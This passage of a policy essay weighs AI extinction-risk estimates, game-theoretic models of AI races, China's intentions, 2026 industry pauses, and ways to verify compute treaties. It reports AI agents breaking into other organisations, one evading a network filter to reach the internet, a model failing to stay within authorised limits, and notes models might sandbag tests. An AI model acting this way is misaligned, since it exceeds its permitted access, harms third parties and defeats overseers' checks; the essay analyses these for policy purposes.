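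Forecasters with good records gave much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events) put it at 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments and hardly changed their estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, so it is unclear how far their skill extends to an unprecedented event decades away.

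Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such concepts. This could be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because worried people are more likely to study them.

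All three surveys predate the July break-in, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Its contributors include prominent sceptics as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who take the risk of extinction seriously, so it is most useful as a record of what people who disagree can accept. It does not estimate the chance of extinction. Inside Privacy reports that it finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk from biological weapons. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that progress up to 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate, and that tests before release do not always predict how a model will behave. The UN's Scientific Panel sounded more alarmed in September, after the break-in, but it hasn't estimated the chance of extinction either.

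### The case for scepticism

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the sceptics among the report's contributors, have made the most developed case against expecting a sudden catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around them, which took about forty years. They expect that hospitals, banks and armies will also need time to trust AI with important decisions, which people can use to find its faults and limit what it controls.

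The biology trial fits this view well. AI had outscored most virologists on a written test, yet it did not help novices finish the work in a laboratory. Anyone who judged the danger by the test score would have greatly overestimated the practical effect.

The Hugging Face incident fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. The main model had no customers, but it still harmed another company while its developer was testing it. Slow adoption protects people from a bad product but does little to contain an accident inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary computer security is the remedy, and better security would have made the attack harder. The two sides disagree about whether it would contain a much more capable system.

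Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, superintelligence is further away than many developers say. But today's models can hack into companies, so his argument weakens the case for extinction risk more than the case for lesser harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can price fire insurance because there have been many fires, but there are no past cases of AI extinction to count and no accepted theory for calculating the odds. They are right that the estimates are weak, but a government still has to judge how large the risk is, because ignoring it also makes sense only if it is small.

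### How much danger each position needs

It may be easier to ask how large the risk would have to be to justify each policy. Some would make sense even if there were no chance of extinction. The break-ins of 2026 are reason enough for shared incident reports, a hotline between Washington and Beijing, and a UN panel that assesses evidence, since these cost little and delay almost nothing.

Stronger measures do more harm if they delay useful medicine. The table below extends the earlier invented example of a five-year delay and assumes that each measure would remove a quarter of the risk.

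| Measure | Risk needed if AI would save 2 million lives a year | Risk needed if AI would save 30 million lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that delay AI by three months | 0.025% | 0.375% |
| Five-year halt | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| Twenty-year halt | 2% | 30% |

A small chance of an irreversible loss can justify an inspection treaty without justifying every form of halt. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should accept the inspections and reject the twenty-year halt, whichever estimate of AI's benefits they use. They should accept the five-year halt only if the benefits are modest. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be just high enough to justify inspections.

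Other assumptions would change these thresholds. A long halt might remove more than a quarter of the risk, which would lower them, as would exempting medical AI or counting future generations. Justifying the bombing of a rival's data centre would take a far higher risk than justifying any of these measures, because the bombing could start a nuclear war.

These figures will not persuade someone who expects a treaty to put a more reckless country ahead in AI. A treaty with that effect would increase the risk, so no level of danger would justify it.

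## Does competition make restraint irrational?

The fear that a treaty would put a more reckless country ahead rests on the belief that any developer who slows down alone will lose, so none will, even though each might prefer that everyone slow down. Researchers have modeled this belief mathematically. In some models, competition leads sensible people to take terrible risks. In others, once the shared danger is large enough, holding back is in a developer's own interest, as long as its rival holds back too.

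### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a widely cited model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

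Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by D and has chosen safety level s. The team behind can do one of two things:

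- It can accept defeat. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the team behind values that success at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and expects about s − D.

The other team gains nothing by overtaking the leader as long as s − D is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1, without being overtaken. If it chose a level above D/e, the other team would drop some precautions and pass it.

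With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The technology and the lead are the same in both cases, so the extra 30 percentage points of risk come entirely from how much more the teams hate losing to each other when e = 1.

Doubling the lead to 0.6 would do as much good as halving the enmity. This supports Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead, though Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little sign that the Trump administration would use one to improve safety. A policy can also change both numbers. American chip controls are meant to increase D, but they may also increase e if they make China fear an American victory more.

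Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to teams with e = 1 whose capabilities can range from 0 to 2, so a difference in capability can matter up to twice as much as the choice between full precautions and none.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
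| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner is more likely to have a close rival. When they don't know even their own, each team risks less by cutting corners, because it probably wouldn't have won anyway. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because the winner will probably be strong enough to win without cutting corners.

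More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their positions in the race, because a leader that sees a rival just behind it will drop its precautions. But the teams in this model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how fast they need to go. The result therefore may not count against letting outside evaluators into AI companies, even though evaluators might reveal how close the race is.

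The model leaves out a lot more. It has only one race, which ends when somebody wins. All teams feel the same enmity, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Safety always slows teams down in the model, though OpenAI lost weeks of training in 2026 after an accident that better containment might have prevented. The most questionable case is e = 1, where teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and this case produces the highest risks. Many Chinese officials would hate to see the United States win, but few can think that it would be as bad as everyone dying.

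### When restraint becomes the selfish choice

The teams in that model choose how carefully to build. Governments also have to choose whether to race at all, and a simpler game describes that choice. Suppose a government scores the four possible outcomes, from best to worst, as racing alone (4), mutual restraint (3), mutual racing (2), and restraining alone (1).

Racing earns the government 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. The government should therefore race whatever the rival does, and the rival reasons in the same way. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they call restraint irrational.

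These scores leave out the possibility of disaster. Let L be the expected loss from a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, meaning its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. If a catastrophe would cost each side 100 points and racing creates a 2% chance of one, L is 2. Subtracting L from every outcome in which somebody races gives these scores:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
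|---|---|---|
| **The government restrains** | 3 | 1 − L |
| **The government races** | 4 − L | 2 − L |

Once L is greater than 1, racing against a rival that restrains earns less than 3, so neither side gains by breaking mutual restraint. But if the rival races, the government still does better by racing, because the danger is already there and restraint would only add a defeat. Mutual racing is therefore stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they think the others will desert.

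The problem is now one of trust, and the table shows how much a government needs. Compared with racing, restraint gains L − 1 if the rival restrains and loses 1 if the rival races, so restraint is the better bet when the probability that the rival restrains is more than 1/L. The government has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will restrain if L is 1.25, more than 50% sure if L is 2, and more than 25% sure if L is 4.

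*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument with explicit probabilities. An agreement not to build superintelligence becomes stable when the chance of doom passes a threshold, which depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

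The post correctly adds that fear of losing doesn't affect this threshold, because the threshold comes from comparing racing alone with mutual restraint, and the government doesn't lose in either case. But fear of losing greatly affects how much a government needs to trust its rival. Suppose the score for restraining alone is −3 instead of 1, because the government expects its rival to dominate it forever. With L at 2, it now has to be more than 83% sure that its rival will also show restraint, instead of 50%. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a good reason to demand strong proof that China is keeping an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be unstable.

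The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If Beijing thinks L is 2 and Washington thinks it is 0.5, Washington gets 3.5 by racing alone and 3 by restraining. Washington will therefore race, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too. Restraint requires both governments to believe in the danger and each to know that the other does. A scientific finding that American and Chinese officials both accept could therefore do more for restraint than a more alarming one that only one side believes.

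Two changes to the game would make restraint easier. The first is that a second racer adds to the danger, as each careless developer did in the earlier ten-developer example. If joining the race adds more than 1 to the expected loss, a government should hold back even when its rival races. The post's author accepts in the comments that this can happen if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

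The second change is to play the game many times. Even with the original scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a government can promise to hold back until its rival races, and then to race forever. A cheat gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round, so governments that care enough about the future do better by not cheating. But this threat fails if a cheat can win the whole contest before its rival notices, so both sides would need to detect cheating while there was still time to respond.

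### What later models add

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines races between states for risky technologies. Later authors have mostly asked what an outsider or a treaty could change.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, models two identical countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risk. If the benefit of being first outweighs the drawbacks of haste, both tend to speed up. If the drawbacks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham, Kavner and Moon expect incentives to favour haste until governments have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it can't show whether the two could agree not to build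 it.

Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), found that adding a cumulative risk of catastrophe to a game of this kind could create the conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also considers when self-interest would lead a country to support a moratorium. It includes uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, which makes a leader less sure of winning. But it assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so someone who thinks the risk is 1% has no reason to accept its conclusions.

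Companies face a similar choice. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that earn more as their own technology improves and less as their rivals' technology does. Progress by any of them raises the risk of a disaster that hurts all of them. When that risk is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies can't clearly see whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and waits for another to quit.

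*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes research by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities also make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information about rivals is dangerous, but the newer models differ in letting firms respond to each other over time. Learning that a rival is close gives a firm reason to hurry in a single race without agreements, whereas under an agreement, seeing that the rival has not sped up can give it reason not to speed up either. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager as evidence that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

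A third party might also change the incentives by making computing power cheaper or more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that cheaper computing power can help or harm safety, depending on whether extra computing does more for safety or for performance. If one developer is much more careful than the others, subsidising that developer can be the best policy. In practice, a government would struggle to identify the careful developer, because others may be good at sounding careful.

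All these models assume that the players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested real people in a simplified race. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their general appetite for risk alone didn't explain the results. A laboratory game can't reproduce the pressures on a president or a chief executive, but if the result carries over, a policy of keeping a rival behind may make the rival less careful.

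### Whether China is racing

Most of these games assume two players who both want to win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that this assumption is wrong about China. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

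He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China the same year that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was close, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national goal. The leaders wanted factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, to make the economy less dependent on cheap exports. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the government's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits the government only to "explore development paths" towards it.

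Public plans are weak evidence about secret intentions, because a government that was racing might say the same things. Computing power is harder to hide, and it provides the best reason to doubt that Beijing is secretly running a huge project to build superintelligence. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a crash programme would have to gather many of them in one place, and Transformer reports no sign that the government has tried to do this.

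The evidence is weaker for Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. This is far less than the largest American companies spend, but more than a company would need just to help shops and factories use chatbots.

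There is good evidence that Americans promoted the story. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI version of the Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission on the government's AI plan.

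A claim can be true even if companies profit from it, and many officials sincerely believe this one. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Altman and Dario Amodei both said a more democratic world depended on democratic countries reaching AGI first. Transformer has connections of its own, and its article discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported some of the organisations that shaped President Biden's policy on China.

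Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do think a race to AGI exists, but between American companies. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between the superpowers. The difference matters because Congress could slow an American race by passing a law. If China isn't racing, the government is citing a foreign rival as the reason it can't regulate companies in California.

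### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, question whether anyone can win. The race to the moon ended with a landing, but AI can keep improving, and new methods seldom stay secret for long. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built the model, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published a rival four months later.

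This affects how much a country would lose by holding back alone. If Chinese developers partly rely on methods that American companies work out first, an American pause would slow them down too. They might catch up during the pause, but it would be harder for them to get far ahead. I think this is one of the better arguments against the claim that a pause simply gives China the lead. It has limits, because Chinese developers also invent their own methods, and once they have caught up they can keep advancing without American work to follow.

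The usual reply is that superintelligence would be different, because an AI that could improve itself quickly might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent advantage. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of chips and electricity to slow such a system down. They exaggerate when they add that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. China added roughly 430 gigawatts, a record, but the American grid has about 1,300. Their general point still holds, since a self-improving program would need power stations, and China builds those faster than any other country. An analysis from Australia's Lowy Institute similarly predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow American ones closely even to superintelligence, so the United States would keep a monopoly only if its advantage were decisive immediately.

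If there is no decisive prize, racing while the other side holds back is worth less than 4 in the game, and restraint becomes stable at a lower level of danger. A decisive prize makes racing more tempting but also more dangerous, because a rival facing permanent defeat might attack first.

Describing AI development as a race can also help create one. In the game, each side holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. When America's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, says that "speed wins" in military AI, Chinese planners have less reason for that confidence. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the first line of America's new AI plan, which declared a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

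By November 2026 the rivalry was certainly real, whatever each side was racing for. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in The Straits Times, said after the Shenzhen summit that the United States had made a fundamental choice to engage in strategic competition and that the meeting would not change it. He was describing a contest over trade and chips. A government can compete hard over both and still not want to build a superintelligence.

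Rendall and colleagues think Washington should start with steps that don't depend on trust. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share methods that keep AI under control. They also recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international AI safety forums. These steps lower the danger without requiring anyone to give up a lead. But a developer could use a safety method that needs fewer resources to go faster at the same level of risk, as some drivers speed up when they have better brakes.

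### Anthropic's changed promise

Companies' behaviour gives some evidence of which model fits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

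This is close to what the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts, since a developer with a small lead can take few safety precautions without losing it. It also supports the treaty advocates' warning about voluntary pledges. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a careful company helps nobody by stopping while less careful ones continue. They are right if its competitors are less careful, but every company in a race can believe this about its rivals.

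The new condition binds nobody when several companies are close together, because none of them has a significant lead, and this is when the race is most dangerous. The stag hunt suggests a better condition, to pause if the main competitors also pause. A company that made this promise would risk much less than under Anthropic's old policy and would give competitors a reason to stop. Amodei's call in September for the industry to coordinate its pace is a step in that direction, though Anthropic has not committed to pausing if its main competitors do.

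### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic changed its policy, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work anyway. Most of these stoppages involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The details come mainly from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (both 2026), and from the Press Trust of India.

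| Company | What stopped | For how long | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks (announced 18 August) | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training (reported 31 August) | Its models' break-ins at other organisations |
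| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | No end date given (announced by 25 September) | An agent that got past network controls |

The September pause was much broader than the ones in August. An agent in training had evaded a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused similar work on its best models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

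OpenAI stopped important work twice in three months, with no treaty and apparently without waiting for its competitors to agree. These decisions disprove the strongest claim about competition, that it prevents any leading company from ever stopping.

However, they don't show that companies will restrain themselves for the sake of everyone else. In the game, the loss falls equally on both sides, but in 2026 much of it fell on the company that caused the accident. By September a US senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI therefore had ordinary commercial reasons to pause. A company has much less reason to stop alone when the danger would hurt everyone equally, and only years later.

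The pauses were also short. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, a two-week pause in all progress would shrink the lead by about a twelfth. But OpenAI paused only particular kinds of training while other work continued.

OpenAI's August pauses did it no obvious harm, though it is hard to tell whether rivals gained. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and four days later the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model level with Anthropic's best, with a score of 53. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September, up from about $40 billion reported in mid-August. Those figures are uncertain, but they give no sign that customers were leaving.

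By the end of September, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 had moved ahead with a score of 58. Anthropic released the model on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broad pause, so it must have finished nearly all the work before then, and the pause doesn't explain its lead. Any benefit to competitors from the pause would show in models released later. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably did set OpenAI back somewhat, because Google announced its own new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, although it restricted access at first.

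Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, was dealing with its own accidents that summer, so it was not free to use the August pause to pull ahead. A harder test would be a leading company stopping for six months because of a danger to the public, while its competitors had no accidents of their own and kept going.

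## Could an agreement be verified?

When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on the company's own account. A rival government would want better evidence before pausing its own projects.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification lists three things it would help a government to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Most proposals focus on the chips because they are harder to hide than a training method, which an engineer can remember, or a model, which can be stored on a few hard drives.

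In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe four ways a developer could cheat. It could lie about its work in a declared data centre, describe the work honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rules, do extra work there without reporting it, or use a secret data centre. A sensible cheat will choose the method least likely to fail, so even perfect monitoring of known data centres is of little use if hidden ones are easy to build.

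### Finding the chips

A registry of chips and their owners, like the one Belfield proposes, could work well for new chips, because so few companies make them. The MIRI draft treaty would give countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s and require two weeks' notice of any later move. Registering older chips is harder, and Scher and colleagues note that China is building its own chip supply chain.

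Records can also be false. American agencies are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Investigators also had to check on site, and the case was still open in November 2026. A frontier training run takes a few months, so an inquiry that slow could easily end after the model had been trained.

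In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, promised to cooperate against the smuggling of AI technology (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). This may make false records harder to pass off, but China is not one of the partners and would have little reason to trust a registry they ran.

A chip's reply time can reveal roughly where it is. A trusted server sends a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres, which rules out China. A slow answer proves less, because a busy network can delay it. The method can also fail if the chip's owner extracts the key and has a different machine reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods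 for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the method as novel but not invasive.

The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would make the Bureau of Industry and Security require location tracking on exported chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee has passed it and that the Senate's annual defence bill includes a version. A treaty would also have to track the chips in American data centres.

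Satellites can find large undeclared data centres by their size, cooling equipment and power lines. Electricity records can confirm that a building uses far more power than a warehouse should. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

The risk from a hidden cluster depends on how much computing it could do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% use and lower-precision arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast. Either way, sixteen chips are too slow to be much use for breaking the main limit, which is a good reason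 to start compulsory registration at sixteen.

The table repeats the five-year calculation for larger clusters. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Hidden H100s | Power draw | Could other states find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Very difficult | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Difficult | 9.5 months | 79 years |
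| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Yes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP mainly have to find clusters of 10,000 chips or more, which is realistic, but for a limit of 10²⁴ they have to find clusters of 1,000 or even 100. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford.

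### What a known data centre is doing

Inspectors can already visit data centres, count the chips and check their serial numbers, but they can't see what a chip is calculating, and visits take a lot of labour. The most demanding audits would combine surprise visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a judgment that such audits are not yet feasible.

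One crude control would be to allow only slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model have to exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions. If inspectors made sure the connections were slow, the owner could run existing models but couldn't easily train a large new one.

Power meters inside the building can show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips use. This works badly if the building also does a lot of other computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends separate data centres for AI, and estimates this would take one to two years.

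More precise methods use devices on the chips or beside them. Some AI chips already have security features that can restrict which software they run and sign a record of what they did. Such features could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but skilled attackers can probably defeat the current versions. Scher and colleagues think features able to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones could be ready in months. Owners would then need one to two years to retrofit existing chips, or perhaps four to replace them.

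Devices beside the chips could arrive sooner. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes one such system:

1. The company declares each job that its data centre runs.
2. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record the data that passes through.
3. Checkers choose some of the jobs and run them again on separate computers.
4. If the results don't match the record, the company has to explain why.

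The checkers can repeat a random sample of a company's work rather than all of it. If the company lies about 5% of its work, a sample of 100 pieces has a 99.4% chance of including at least one false piece. If it lies about only 1%, the chance falls to 63%, and the checkers would have to repeat about 460 pieces to raise it to 99%. They also need to distinguish lies from innocent differences, because the same AI calculation can give slightly different results on different machines.

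*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler version that records only the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Neither design can detect an undeclared data centre.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that engineers might design and install devices beside the chips after as little as several months of focused work. They judge that the whole system would take longer, and that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They leave the cost open. Repeating 1% of the work of a $10 billion data centre might take about $100 million of similar hardware, not counting the taps, the guards and any delay to the company's own work.

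These estimates come mostly from people who want such systems built. Cankaya's blog post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers had mostly agreed on what a first version should contain. Agreement on a design is still a long way from a device that has survived a determined attack by Chinese or American intelligence.

### Whether a model passed its tests

Inspectors who test a model also need to know that it is the one the company uses. A company can calculate a short code from a model's weights, and altering even one weight would almost certainly change the code. If the tested model and the model in the data centre have the same code, they are almost certainly the same model.

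An international body could confirm that every model had passed an agreed test and still miss the danger. A model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly at, say, designing a virus, or it might become more dangerous once a user gives it better tools. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model scored below some limit is a different problem from choosing a limit that keeps people safe.

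### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

Human sources can reveal things that hardware can't, such as a plan to build a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but not certain to work, because much depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

If a secret project employs 200 people, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 87%. That falls to about 18% if the project employs only 20 people, or if fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1%. A Chinese engineer who reports a military project risks prison, and so might an American who reveals classified work to a foreign inspector. An agreement would have to give such people a safe way to make contact, legal protection and perhaps a home abroad for their families. Inspectors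 could also interview staff directly, but a well-rehearsed employee may be able to lie convincingly.

Intelligence services can steal documents, intercept messages and recruit spies without the other side's permission. They are the best check on whether a country has declared all its data centres. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could reliably show all the computing a rival does. A government may also be unable to publish what its spies found without exposing them, and after the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, other countries may not accept its word.

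### Inspections that expose secrets

A foreign inspector might learn a company's training methods, steal its model weights or, in a military data centre, find out which targets an army is studying. A state could reasonably conclude that obeying the agreement would make it less safe.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the countries would build and guard together. An American company would send in encrypted copies of its code and data, and China would send in secret tests. The neutral computers would run the tests and release only the result, such as "pass" or "fail". In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried something similar on a small scale with Anthropic, using security features already built into chips.

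Both sides would still have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, soon after American legislators proposed tracking exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, but nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya's design would therefore let each side repeat the calculations on computers it trusts, under strict limits on what information can leave.

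Military sites are the hardest problem. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but a government that planned to cheat would put its secret project at one of these sites. Harack and colleagues are even less hopeful about AI in weapons, and expect only limited verification after five years of work. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs human approval to fire, then change its software the next day.

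### How compute limits age

A limit on training compute becomes weaker as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years, so an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would then fit under a 10²⁴ limit. At sixfold a year, this would take about 2.6 years.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The limit would hold for nearly eight years at the slow end of that range and less than three at the fast end. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that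 one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

The registration threshold would have to fall as well. If a country can safely leave at most sixteen H100s unmonitored today, and that number falls by a factor of three each year, it would be about five after one year and a single chip after two and a half. Inspectors would then have to worry about home computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce such agreements, does not cover consumer graphics chips.

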